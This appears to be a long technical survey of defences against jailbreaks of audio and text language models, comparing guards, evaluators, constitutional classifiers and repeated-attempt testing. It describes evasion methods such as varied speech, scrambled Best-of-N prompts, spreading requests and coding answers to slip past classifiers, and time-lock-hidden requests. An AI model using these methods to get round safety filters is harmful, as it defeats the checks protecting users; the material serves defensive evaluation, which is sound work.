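Tuned noise depends on exact details of the sound and means nothing to a listener, so a service can damage it and still keep the words. But a noise filter cannot remove a strong accent, a sad voice or a fast delivery, because these are part of the speech. Correcting speed and pitch brings some recordings closer to a standard form, but removing an accent or an emotion would require software to regenerate the sentence in another voice.

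A transcript does the same job with fewer resources. If the service passes the model only the transcript, two people who say the same words send the same input, whatever their accents or moods. The transcript also leaves out tuned noise that adds no words. If the noise causes a transcription error, the guard and the model at least receive the same incorrect text.

Replacing speech with a transcript discards everything in the sound except the words. A bank's telephone assistant could probably manage without its customers' tone of voice, but a language tutor needs the audio to correct pronunciation.

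### Ten open models compared

Most audio defences come with tests that their own developers designed. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (May 2026) tested two defences under the same conditions on ten open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. One was VoiceSHIELD (spelled "VoiceShield" in the paper). The other was a defensive prompt, a short instruction to answer harmless requests normally, even on sensitive topics, and to refuse harmful ones.

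They used a voice generator to turn 100 harmful and 100 harmless written requests into speech. Three of the attacks changed the wording of the harmful requests. Two changed only how each request sounded, apart from some translation, and used 20 versions of it:

- The varied speech differed in language, accent, emotion, speaking rate, and the apparent age and sex of the speaker.
- The varied signal processing started from one recording and changed features such as speed, pitch, volume, noise, echo and compression.

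Either attack counted as successful on a request if at least one of the 20 versions got a harmful answer. The table gives this measure, coverage at 20, averaged over the ten models. A score of 1 would mean the attack succeeded on every request.

| | No defence | VoiceShield guard | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 0.071 | 0.044 | 0.003 |
| Explicit jailbreak wording | 0.176 | 0.004 | 0.073 |
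| Role-play | 0.376 | 0.162 | 0.097 |
| Request hidden among harmless tasks | 0.165 | 0.152 | 0.093 |
| Varied speech | 0.458 | 0.441 | 0.098 |
| Varied signal processing | 0.223 | 0.189 | 0.022 |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.171 | 0.307 | 0.461 |

The guard stopped nearly all the explicit jailbreaks but did almost nothing against varied speech. Language may explain much of that failure, because the guard's developers trained it only on English, and 1,717 of the 2,000 recordings in the varied-speech test were in nine other languages. The result therefore gives little evidence of how well the guard handles accents or emotions in English. The guard also did poorly on requests hidden among harmless tasks, which is consistent with how it averages over the whole recording.

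The guard also blocked harmless speech far more often than in its developers' test, where they reported false alarms on 0.15% of safe recordings, such as requests for the weather or a timer. In this comparison, the guard raised refusals of harmless requests by 13.6 percentage points. These requests can touch on subjects such as drugs or fraud, so they are much easier to mistake for harmful ones.

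The defensive prompt worked much better against both kinds of altered sound, but the defended models refused nearly half of all harmless requests. Few services could accept that. The trade-off varied greatly between models, as these three show:

| Model | Varied speech, before → after | Harmless requests refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MiDashengLM 7B | 0.600 → 0.230 | 0.05 → 0.14 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.550 → 0.010 | 0.06 → 0.53 |
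| MOSS-Audio 4B | 0.120 → 0.220 | 0.56 → 0.75 |

On MOSS-Audio 4B, the prompt made both figures worse, so an operator has to test such a prompt on its own model. Peng and colleagues found a similar loss of accuracy. The most protective of their three prompts lowered the average score on spoken multiple-choice questions from 40.3% to 34.0%, and one model's score fell from 36.0% to 9.7%.

Feng and colleagues did not test a guard that reads transcripts, but one might have done well. In a sample of 160 recordings with altered signals that they checked, Whisper got only 1.9% of the words wrong on average. The recordings that defeated Peng and colleagues' recogniser were probably altered more strongly. For example, Feng and colleagues kept changes of speed within about 25%, whereas the Best-of-N range extends to triple speed. For mild changes, a good transcript and a multilingual text guard may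 be a better first defence than a classifier that works on the audio itself.

All the voices in the comparison were synthetic, and all the models were open. Commercial voice assistants have other safeguards and may behave differently.

Some developers alter the audio to strengthen the model's own refusals instead of removing anything. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) describes ALMGuard as a pioneering example. According to Feng and colleagues, it makes small changes to selected frequency bands, which activate the model's safety training but hardly affect the meaning. An operator can use it without retraining the model, but it could still fail on a request that the model would not refuse even in plain speech.

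### Accents, speech impairments, noise and other languages

A screening system makes more mistakes on voices that were rare in its training data. Ranjan and colleagues trained and tested VoiceSHIELD on 6,310 short studio recordings by voice actors, and did not document the actors' accents. VoiceSHIELD's only false alarm was a recording with a non-native accent and two people talking at once. One recording is not enough to draw conclusions about accents in general, but it is the kind of error to expect from such training data. Noise can also cause a system to miss harmful requests as well as block innocent ones. Four of the seven malicious recordings that VoiceSHIELD missed had heavy background noise, such as the sound of a restaurant.

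Accents can also affect the model behind the guard. Peng and colleagues gave the same harmful requests to 12 models in four English accents. On average, the models gave harmful answers to 22.1% of requests in American and British accents, 23.8% in an Australian accent and 24.5% in an Indian accent. The averages differed little, but individual models varied more. Spirit LM's rate rose from 27.2% in the American accent to about 40% in the other three, while SALMONN's fell from 38.6% in the American accent to 19.1% in the British one.

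Changing the language had a larger effect. The average fell to between 6.5% for Russian and 18.9% for Chinese, possibly because many of the models understood these languages poorly. Poor comprehension is hardly protection, since a model that can't follow a harmful request probably can't follow a harmless one either. Qwen2-Audio's figure rose instead, from 7.3% in English to 27.2% in Portuguese.

Transcripts are less reliable in some languages too. In Feng and colleagues' checks, Whisper got 2.3% of words wrong in English and 29.2% in Italian, even though the voices were synthetic and had no added noise. A few very bad transcripts probably account for most of the Italian figure, since 95% of the Italian recordings had at most a third of their words wrong. An operator checking only the average error across all languages would miss such failures. Transcripts are likely to be even worse when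 people switch languages mid-sentence, because many recognisers expect one language at a time.

None of these studies tested people with speech impairments, for whom the procedure could easily fail. A person with slurred speech after a stroke may talk slowly, and software that mistakes this for a slowed recording would speed it up and make it harder to transcribe. A stammer adds syllables and pauses, which makes the estimate of speed less accurate. A guard that detects synthetic speech may misclassify someone who speaks through an electronic voice device.

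Services can reduce this harm with a few design choices:

- Correct speed and pitch only in a copy for the guard, and keep the uncorrected transcript as well.
- Treat an unusual voice or a poor transcript as a reason for closer screening, never as enough to reject the request.
- Show or read back the transcript when the recogniser is unsure, so that the user can correct it.
- Let users type instead, and screen the typed request in the usual way.

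The operator should also measure how often the system refuses harmless requests from each group of speakers, because the average could look acceptable even if one group can hardly get an answer. Feng and colleagues are concerned that safety may vary with accent, age and other features of a voice, but their results don't break refusals down by speaker group.

### The delay in live conversation

A delay that nobody notices in a text chat can make a spoken conversation awkward. Ranjan and colleagues give these times for VoiceSHIELD:

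| Hardware | Verdict only | Verdict and transcript |
|---|---|---|
| High-end graphics card | 45–60 ms | 180–220 ms |
| Mid-range graphics card | 90–120 ms | 280–350 ms |
| Laptop processor | 250–300 ms | 600–700 ms |

They estimate that a separate recogniser followed by a text guard would take 250 to 320 milliseconds. In Feng and colleagues' comparison, the guard took 136 milliseconds. For requests that all ten models answered, this was about 2% of the 6.3 seconds taken by the undefended models and the automatic judge. The same delay would be much more noticeable in a commercial assistant that starts speaking within a second.

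A guard can save time on requests it blocks, because the model never has to answer them. Among requests that every model refused, the guard reduced the average time from 2.79 to 1.96 seconds. The defensive prompt appeared to save time on answered requests as well, at 4.5 seconds. However, only two requests got an answer from all ten models with that prompt, and the answers were shorter.

These times start when the recording ends. In a live conversation, a service can screen overlapping pieces while the user is still talking, but it can't judge the whole request until the last word, which may change the meaning. The model can begin preparing its answer in the meantime, as long as the service plays nothing and the model takes no action until the guard has finished. The service can run copies at different speeds through the recogniser in parallel, which takes more computing but adds little delay.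 If the recogniser remains unsure, the assistant can ask the user to repeat the request.

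## Judging the request after cleaning

Cleaning can turn a scrambled harmful request into a clear one, so a service still has to decide whether to answer the cleaned text.

### Keywords, guard models and evaluators

The check that takes the least computation is a search for words on a forbidden list. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) calls such rules syntactic, because software can apply them by looking for a pattern. A ban on instructions for committing crimes is semantic, because it concerns what the text means. "Which cleaning products must I never mix?" and "Which cleaning products should I mix to make my neighbour ill?" share most of their words, so a list that blocks one will probably block the other. A list can still find a particular known string with very little computation.

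A trained guard model learns its policy from labelled examples and usually gives a quick verdict, but the operator generally has to retrain it to change what it blocks. The operator can instead give a general language model the policy as a written instruction and ask it to evaluate each request. The operator can then change the policy by editing a sentence, but a large model that reasons about every request is slow and expensive.

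Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic compared the two approaches in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They set up Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an evaluator in three ways: with a plain instruction, with step-by-step reasoning, and with 32 worked examples. Guards trained from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku blocked more jailbreaks than any of the three, refused fewer ordinary requests and cost less. The researchers were testing their own system and used a collection of attacks to set its thresholds, so its advantage may be smaller elsewhere.

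### Defense Against the Dark Prompts

An evaluator needs no training data, and one did very well against scrambled text. Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues (2025) tested it on Best-of-N prompts in *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*. Before a prompt reaches the main model, a second language model checks it for anything that could be dangerous to answer or could be an attempt to trick the main model. This evaluator writes out its reasoning and ends with "yes" or "no".

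A model can answer the same question differently each time, so the evaluator votes repeatedly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet voted five times on each prompt, and the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was less consistent, voted 25 times. Each "yes" adds two points and each "no" subtracts one. If y of n votes are "yes", the score is

2y − (n − y) = 3y − n

The system blocks the prompt if the score is positive, meaning more than a third of the votes are "yes". Two out of five are enough, as are nine out of 25. The system discards any reply that doesn't end in "yes" or "no", which was a problem only with Llama. If that leaves 24 votes and eight are "yes", the score is exactly zero. The published rule doesn't cover a score of zero, but a cautious operator would block the prompt in that case.

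More votes reduce the role of chance. If a harmless prompt had an independent 10% chance of a "yes" on each vote, five votes would block it about 8% of the time and 25 votes about 0.05%. Armstrong and colleagues found that 12 votes seemed to be enough for Llama. An operator can reduce computation by stopping once the remaining votes can't change the result.

The researchers used the 1,045 successful prompts that the Best-of-N team published. They also repeated the attack, sending Llama 5,000 altered copies of each of the 159 HarmBench requests. Of these 795,000 copies, 26,946 (3.4%) got a harmful answer. They then gave the evaluators 1,000 successful and 1,000 failed copies, chosen at random, along with three other sets of prompts.

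| Prompts | Number | Blocked by Claude | Blocked by Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published Best-of-N successes | 1,045 | 1,045 | 1,045 |
| Successes in the repeated attack | 1,000 | 999 | 998 |
| Failures in the repeated attack | 1,000 | 995 | 1,000 |
| Other altered copies | 1,590 | 1,589 | 1,589 |
| Unaltered harmful requests | 159 | 159 | 157 |
| Normal prompts | 250 | 0 | 1 |

Most of the missed prompts asked for slanted political articles or offensive writing, not dangerous instructions. Both evaluators allowed one scrambled three-word request for racist abuse, although they blocked the same request in normal spelling. Such a short request provides little context for working out the scrambled words, and both evaluators would probably have blocked it if the spelling had been repaired first.

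### Is a readable request easy to judge?

Armstrong and colleagues argue that an altered request has to be clear enough for the main model to answer but obscure enough for the evaluator to miss, and that these requirements conflict. Their best evidence comes from using Llama in both roles. As an evaluator, it blocked 998 of 1,000 prompts that it had answered harmfully as an assistant, so it probably understood the prompts it failed to refuse.

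The test was easier for the evaluator than a real attack, because nobody had chosen the prompts to get past it. A real attacker could keep sending copies until one passed the evaluator and got an answer from the main model. The researchers expect their defence to make Best-of-N about 500 times harder, but they did not run the attack against the defended system. They tested only text, so the results may not apply to images or speech.

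The evaluator may also have reacted to the scrambling, since its instructions told it to look for tricks. Llama blocked a slightly larger share of altered requests than of plain ones, and the researchers think the alterations may have looked suspicious. None of the 250 normal prompts was scrambled, so the study doesn't show whether the evaluator would block the misspelt soup request. If it would, it could also block many messages from dyslexic users. An operator could avoid this by giving the evaluator the cleaned text, but the evaluator could then no longer use odd spelling as a sign of a trick.

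Even for ordinary spelling, 250 prompts are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. With no false alarms in 250 prompts, the true rate could still be about 1.2%, since a system with that rate would produce none in about 5% of such tests. At that rate, a service that receives a million harmless requests a day would refuse about 12,000 of them. The rate could be higher for questions about medicines or computer security, which are easier to mistake for harmful requests.

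The argument fails if the main model understands a cipher that the evaluator can't read. An evaluator that understands every word can still miss the harm if the attacker has made the request sound innocent.

### Training on altered examples

Normalisation reduces many forms of a request to one before the guard classifies it. Training on altered examples instead teaches the guard to classify every form the same way. A trained guard may recognise alterations that were not in its training data, but this is not guaranteed. An operator can combine both methods, as Mady and colleagues did with detectors of AI-written text.

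Sharma and colleagues trained their guards from a written list of allowed and forbidden topics, which they call a constitution. For chemical weapons, the constitution allows explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. They had a language model write requests and answers for each topic, then altered these using translation, paraphrasing and known jailbreak techniques, alone and in combination. They also had a model invent new attacks. One guard judges prompts and another judges answers. The answer guard gives a new verdict after every token, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through.

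For the first version, Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most questions in a field. About 183 active participants spent an estimated total of 4,720 hours trying. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's. But this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless in practice.

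The testers tried encodings and text in images, but their most successful methods were rewording requests to sound innocent and eliciting very long answers, which scored well because of their length. Cleaning the form of the input would not have stopped either method.

The researchers then improved the guards and tested them on questions about chemical weapons. The attacks included kinds of alteration that were not in the training data. The guards reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to less than 5%. Refusals on 5,000 real conversations rose by only 0.38 percentage points, although the increase was larger for questions about chemistry. The guards added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Training on more kinds of alteration generally made the guards more accurate, but the published averages don't show how well they handle scrambled letters alone.

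### Judging the prompt and answer together

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could get past the prompt guard by spreading a request across a long, harmless text and having the model reassemble it. They could get past the answer guard by having the model reply in code words that made sense only when read with the prompt. Both methods can make the model less capable. Two attacks that split the request and disguised the answer cut Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. Cunningham and colleagues warn that attackers could probably find versions that reduce the model's capability less.

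Their solution was an exchange classifier, a guard that checks each part of the answer together with the prompt. Running it on all traffic took 50% more compute than the two older guards, so they added a lighter guard that screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier.

In the final version, that first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's internal vectors. The model computes these vectors anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Its score rises only if several neighbouring tokens look harmful, so a single odd word doesn't trigger it. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger guard, and the system then combined both scores.

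The table compares the four designs. A serious jailbreak is one that got the model to answer at least six of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Serious jailbreaks found | Cost relative to the older design | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer guards | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
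| Cheap guard, then stronger guard | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then stronger guard | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The cost saving is clear, but the evidence of better protection is weaker. At the older design's rate, testers would have found only about four serious jailbreaks in 226,000 attempts and about four in 198,000, so chance could explain part of the improvement. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,700 hours. Experts outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version with two separate guards in sequence, using automated tools and considerable effort.

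Cunningham and colleagues highlight a fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the 2025 study. Their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%.

The guards in this study covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Blocking fraud or harassment as well would require more guards, each with its own false alarms. Success rates from different studies also can't be compared directly, because Hong and colleagues found that the measured rate for identical answers changed with how the harmful behaviour was described to the automatic judge.

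### Filters in use in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building advanced AI, or copying the model by training another on its answers. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* explains that the system can refuse a flagged request or pass it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and tell the user. False alarms do less harm when the request is passed on, because a user with a harmless question still gets an answer.

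Anthropic set these filters to be cautious, and CMOtech UK reports that the filters switched models in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure can't be compared with the 0.05% above, which counts single requests on a narrower range of topics.

Three days after the model's release, Anthropic suspended access for all customers to comply with a US government order barring foreign nationals from using it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, the government reportedly acted on warnings that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak that gave access to restricted cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic disagreed with the order and said that probably no developer could currently achieve perfect robustness.

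Anthropic added a new classifier when it restored access, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. During the suspension, the blogger thezvi had argued in *AI #173* that a classifier can't separate offensive from defensive uses this finely without broadly removing the model's ability to code. The extra false alarms partly support this. A programmer fixing a flaw and an attacker exploiting it both have to find it first, so they may send identical requests, and reading the text more accurately doesn't help tell them apart.

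OpenAI also uses filters in two stages. Cunningham and colleagues describe a quick classifier that checks whether a conversation concerns a risky topic, such as biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute and examines only the conversations that do.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay on slowing AI development. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which Amodei judged not good enough for more capable models. The quoted passage gives no error rates, so it is unclear whether the classifiers missed too many attacks, blocked too many harmless requests or both.

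### Why no input filter can be complete

Some researchers argue that no filter can ever be complete. Glukhov and colleagues base one argument on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about computer programs. It states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A prompt can contain a program, so no filter can always determine whether the program in a prompt would do something forbidden.

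The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory, so it does not strictly apply to real machines. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that checking what a program does is also hard in practice, as antivirus developers know. A filter can still be useful without recognising every harmful program.

Their other main argument concerns answers. Suppose a user and a model share a private code in which "onion soup" stands for a forbidden text. A filter that doesn't know the code can't tell whether the answer "onion soup" is about food. The proof makes three assumptions:

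- The model can apply any reversible code that the user describes.
- The user may know how to reverse a code that the filter doesn't know.
- A forbidden text remains forbidden after encoding if the user can decode it.

If the filter reads only the model's answer, any answer could be a forbidden one in code, so the filter must block everything or nothing. The result is much weaker if the filter can also read the prompt, because the user normally has to explain the code there. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict proof does not cover filters that read both, as the exchange classifier does.

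They also describe mosaic prompts, in which a user asks for harmless-looking pieces in separate conversations and assembles them afterwards. No filter that checks one conversation at a time has access to the whole request. But the user has to know how the pieces fit together, which limits how much this method helps a beginner.

### Hiding a request from a faster filter

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to show that a prompt can look completely ordinary and still carry a hidden request. Their main proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long time to solve. A classic puzzle asks for

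r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two secret prime numbers and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes has to square r repeatedly, t times in all, and can't speed this up by using more computers in parallel. The person who made the puzzle can use the primes to take a shortcut.

In a small example, r = 2, n = 3 × 7 = 21 and t = 1,000,000. The solver starts with 2 and squares a million times, keeping the remainder after dividing by 21 each time. The maker can use the two primes to reduce the huge exponent to 4 and get the answer, 2⁴ = 16, at once. Anyone could factor 21, so real puzzles use numbers hundreds of digits long.

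The attack then works as follows:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key.
2. A language model writes an innocent prompt. It normally picks each word partly at random, but here the puzzle and the encrypted request determine those choices.
3. The filter receives what looks like an ordinary prompt, perhaps about onion soup. It lacks the time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution the hidden data look random.
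4. The main model recovers the data from the choice of words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

The prompt contains no misspellings or strange symbols, so normalisation has nothing to undo. A paraphrase might destroy the message by changing the words. Ball and colleagues extend their proof to filters that rewrite prompts, but only for edits that a hidden watermark in the text could survive. They note that fully provable watermarks are beyond the state of the art, so thorough paraphrasing may still work.

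The proof shows that a model vulnerable to this attack can exist, not that current chatbots are vulnerable. An ordinary chatbot would not look for a message in the choice of words. Ball and colleagues concede that their model is contrived, but point out that attackers have exploited other weaknesses that once seemed purely theoretical. The proof also requires the filter to be much faster than the model. In their further proofs, which cover slower, more powerful filters, the model cooperates with the attacker through a shared secret or a public encryption key.

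### Whether the 2026 results in complexity theory matter

Glukhov and colleagues' arguments don't depend on any problem being slow to solve, so faster algorithms can't affect them. Ball and colleagues' proofs do, because they rely on the existence of time-lock puzzles, one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) or public-key encryption, depending on the proof.

*The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, 2026) describes how OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis said that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. The refutation does not overturn the cryptographic assumptions, because encryption can remain secure as long as the time needed to break it grows faster than any fixed power of the key length, even if that growth is slower than exponential. For example, mathematicians have long known how to factor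 large numbers in less than exponential time, and RSA users have responded with longer keys.

The same applies to the factoring record of September 2026. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher used Claude to factor an 896-bit RSA number. Anyone who can factor n can take the shortcut and solve the puzzle quickly, so a puzzle with an n that small is no longer safe. A larger n restores the difficulty for now. Ball and colleagues also cite time-lock puzzles based on Learning With Errors, a problem that doesn't depend on factoring.

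A proof that P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, would undermine all three assumptions. That question was still open in early December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture* (2026). A proof that P and NP differ would not establish the assumptions, because one-way functions might still not exist.

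### Checks beyond the input

These arguments rule out a perfect filter, but a filter can still stop most attacks. Ball and colleagues' main proof concerns filters that run outside the model and are much faster than it. The proof does not rule out detection by a probe inside the model, where a hidden request might become visible once the model has decoded it. Nobody has proved that a probe would catch such a request.

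A filter can also still check answers when the harm is easy to recognise. Ball and colleagues prove that some harmful answers can escape any efficient filter, but their proof covers only harm that is hard to detect, such as the subtly discriminatory effect of a complex business plan. Step-by-step instructions for a weapon are usually much easier to recognise, at least after any code words have been replaced with plain ones.

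The evidence on answer checks is mixed. Armstrong and colleagues had Llama evaluate the answers to the 1,000 successful prompts from their repeated attack, and it blocked only 760 of them. But it blocked the answers to all three prompts that both the Claude and Llama evaluators had missed, so it may work better as an additional check than as a replacement. An answer guard also helped as an additional check when Sharma and colleagues reran a sample of their testers' attacks. About 14% succeeded against the model's safety training alone, 2% with a prompt guard added, and 0.5% with an answer guard as well.

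An answer guard helps only if the service stops an answer as soon as the guard flags it. In Sharma and colleagues' test, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the guard had flagged an answer. This error made one tester's report initially look like a universal jailbreak.

Defending against mosaic prompts requires checking users as well as messages. Glukhov and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from computer security, such as monitoring users and limiting who can reach sensitive tools or data. A service that links a user's conversations could detect when someone requests the parts of a harmful program one at a time. However, it would have to store more private data, and an attacker could spread the requests over several accounts.

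## Testing the defence against repeated attempts and ordinary users

An operator can choose sensible parts for a pipeline and still end up with one that a patient attacker gets through, or one that turns away too many harmless users. Neither problem is visible until someone tests the complete system, with the cleaning, the guard and the answering model in place. A useful test has six steps:

1. Make 100 altered copies of each of at least 100 harmful requests, normalise them, and count how many different texts remain. This gives the collapse rate.
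2. Send every copy through the complete system and record the share that gets a harmful answer, which is the per-attempt success.
3. Use the same results to calculate coverage at 1, 10 and 100 attempts, and add a run of 1,000 if the budget allows.
4. Send harmless requests from different groups of users and record the refusals for each group.
5. Measure the delay on those harmless requests.
6. Repeat the first three steps with an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it.

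The collapse rate is

1 − (distinct texts after normalisation ÷ distinct texts before)

If 100 copies of a request become five, the collapse rate is 95%. A rate near zero means the attacker keeps nearly as many separate chances as before.

Coverage doesn't need a new test for each number of attempts. If k of M stored attempts on a request succeeded, the chance that N of them, picked at random, include at least one success is

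1 − C(M − k, N) ÷ C(M, N)

For a request with 3 successes in 100 attempts, this gives 27% at N = 10. Averaging over all requests gives the coverage.

### A collapse rate of zero

Zhang and colleagues made these measurements on open models in their July 2026 study, *Depth, Not Breadth*. They took 100 HarmBench requests, made 100 copies of each with the published Best-of-N text changes, and had GPT-5 mini judge the answers. Their normalisation step applied NFKC and case folding and collapsed repeated spaces. Every request still had 100 distinct forms afterwards, a collapse rate of 0%.

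Case folding removed the random capitals, but the shuffled and shifted letters still made every copy different. By a rough calculation, the sorted word keys described earlier would still leave about 90 different forms among 100 copies of the soup request, because most copies contain at least one shifted character.

Normalisation without a guard slightly helped the attacker. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the success rate per attempt from 11.3% to 15.0%, probably because the cleaned requests were easier for the model to read. Within 100 attempts per request, the attacker succeeded at least once on 89 of 100 requests, with or without normalisation.

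### Getting past the guard and getting an answer

The researchers then added a guard model, using WildGuard to screen the normalised text in one set-up and Llama Guard 3 to screen the raw text in the other. The last three columns show how many of the 100 requests got at least one harmful answer.

| Defence | Copies past the guard | Requests with a copy past the guard | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
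|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | all | 100 | 89 | 92 | 62 |
| Normalisation and WildGuard | 44.7% | 93 | 78 | 63 | 34 |
| Llama Guard 3 alone | 2.6% | 53 | 16 | 13 | 11 |

Llama Guard 3 stopped more than 97% of the copies, but let through at least one copy of 53 requests, over half the total. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to only 16 of those requests, because it can still refuse or misunderstand a copy that the guard has passed. The model also had few chances to make a mistake, since it received an average of about five copies per admitted request, and often just one. With WildGuard, about 48 copies of each admitted request got through.

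An operator should report both the guard's admission figures and the number of harmful answers. The guard reads a request before the answering model does, so its admission figures stay the same whichever model is behind it, and measuring them doesn't require a judge. The number of harmful answers depends on the model, so the operator has to measure it again after every model update. If a new model refused less often, the number of harmful answers behind Llama Guard 3 could rise from 16 towards 53.

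Zhang and colleagues also put their normalisation step in front of Llama Guard 3. Llama-3.1-8B then gave harmful answers to 23 requests, compared with 16 when the guard was used alone. The difference may be due to chance, and the guard may not have caused it, because the answering model also received the cleaned text. The result still gives no evidence that this kind of cleaning helped.

WildGuard let through more scrambled requests than Llama Guard 3 but fewer paraphrased ones, 67 compared with 86. An operator who tests only scrambled text could therefore choose the wrong guard for a service that mostly faces paraphrased requests.

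### Why averages mislead

WildGuard looks much more effective when measured over a single attempt than over a hundred. With normalisation applied first, it cut the success rate per attempt on Llama-3.1-8B from 11.3% to 6.3%, a reduction of 44%. It cut the number of requests that succeeded at least once in 100 attempts by only 12%, from 89 to 78.

Ji and colleagues' SemanticSmooth, which uses a vote across rewritten copies of the prompt, had the same problem. Zhang and colleagues tested SemanticSmooth on scrambled text and on a second attack that changed the structure of the request instead of its characters.

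| Attack and model | Per-attempt success, before → after | Coverage at 100, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled, Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3% → 3.7% | 89 → 67 |
| Scrambled, Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% → 11.4% | 92 → 84 |
| Scrambled, Gemma-2-9B | 4.3% → 1.9% | 62 → 41 |
| Restructured, Llama-3.1-8B | 50.0% → 32.6% | 95 → 93 |
| Restructured, Qwen2.5-7B | 49.7% → 33.1% | 96 → 92 |
| Restructured, Gemma-2-9B | 51.7% → 2.8% | 97 → 54 |

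On restructured requests, the defence stopped about a third of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded against Llama and Qwen. But when the attacker had 100 tries, it blocked every attempt for only two more requests on Llama and four more on Qwen. The defence worked better against scrambled text, though repeated attempts still succeeded on almost as many requests with Qwen as before. These results may overstate its effectiveness, because the tested version gave its internal judge the original request, which a real defender would not have.

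Two defences can also rank differently by the share of attempts that fail and by the number of requests that eventually get through. On Gemma-2-9B with restructured requests, 99.8% of attempts failed against SAGE, a defence that tells the answering model to assess a request before responding, and 95.6% failed against Llama Guard 3 alone. These figures include attempts that the model itself refused, so they are not filter blocking rates. After 100 attempts per request, 12 requests had succeeded at least once against SAGE and 10 against Llama Guard 3, a gap too small to say which defence was better.

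If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, SAGE would have lost about 18 requests (1 − 0.998^100) and the guard about 99. The guard lost only 10 because all 444 successful attempts against it fell on the same 10 requests, about 44 each. The 23 successful attempts against SAGE were spread over 12 requests. The operator can study a small group of requests that fail this often and perhaps retrain the guard on similar ones. Rare, scattered failures are harder to fix, and a short test may miss them.

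### Screening in a separate step

SAGE was very effective against scrambled text. After 100 attempts, scrambling had succeeded on 3 requests with Llama-3.1-8B and on none with Qwen or Gemma. SAGE did worse against restructured requests, which Zhang and colleagues attribute partly to its design. The model judges the request and answers it in a single response, and its choice of words is partly random, so each new attempt also gets a new verdict.

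To test this, they set the answering model's temperature to zero, which removes nearly all of that randomness. They compared SAGE with SelfDefend, which puts a similar question to a separate model that already runs at temperature zero. The table gives coverage at 100 attempts with restructured requests, before and after the change.

| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
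| None | 96 → 83 | 98 → 86 | 97 → 74 |
| SAGE | 59 → 16 | 17 → 1 | 12 → 0 |
| SelfDefend | 21 → 13 | 20 → 16 | 21 → 17 |

SAGE's failures depended heavily on randomness, while SelfDefend's depended on it much less. The researchers therefore advise operators to screen requests in a separate, deterministic call, which always gives the same verdict on the same text. An attacker then can't get a blocked message past the guard by resending it unchanged.

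A separate check is not always better. SAGE lost fewer requests than SelfDefend on Qwen and Gemma, even with the randomness left in. A deterministic guard also classifies each altered copy separately, so inputs still need good normalisation first. The study did not measure how much delay a separate call adds or how many harmless requests the check would refuse.

Small edits to a defence can matter as much as its design. The researchers changed SAGE's instruction in two ways that they expected to strengthen the defence, but both changes weakened it on all four models they tried. On Qwen, requiring a clear verdict at the end of the assessment raised coverage from 22 requests to 86. An operator should rerun the whole test after editing even one sentence of a guard's instructions.

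### Errors in the test itself

The choice of judge can greatly change the number of attacks counted as successful. With SemanticSmooth on Gemma, GPT-5 mini counted 41 scrambled requests as successful, while WildGuard counted 99 from the same answers. WildGuard tends to flag answers that merely repeat a harmful request, so it is a poor judge of whether the model did the task. GPT-5 mini agreed only partly with one human labeller, scoring 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and none of the labelled answers came from a Best-of-N attack.

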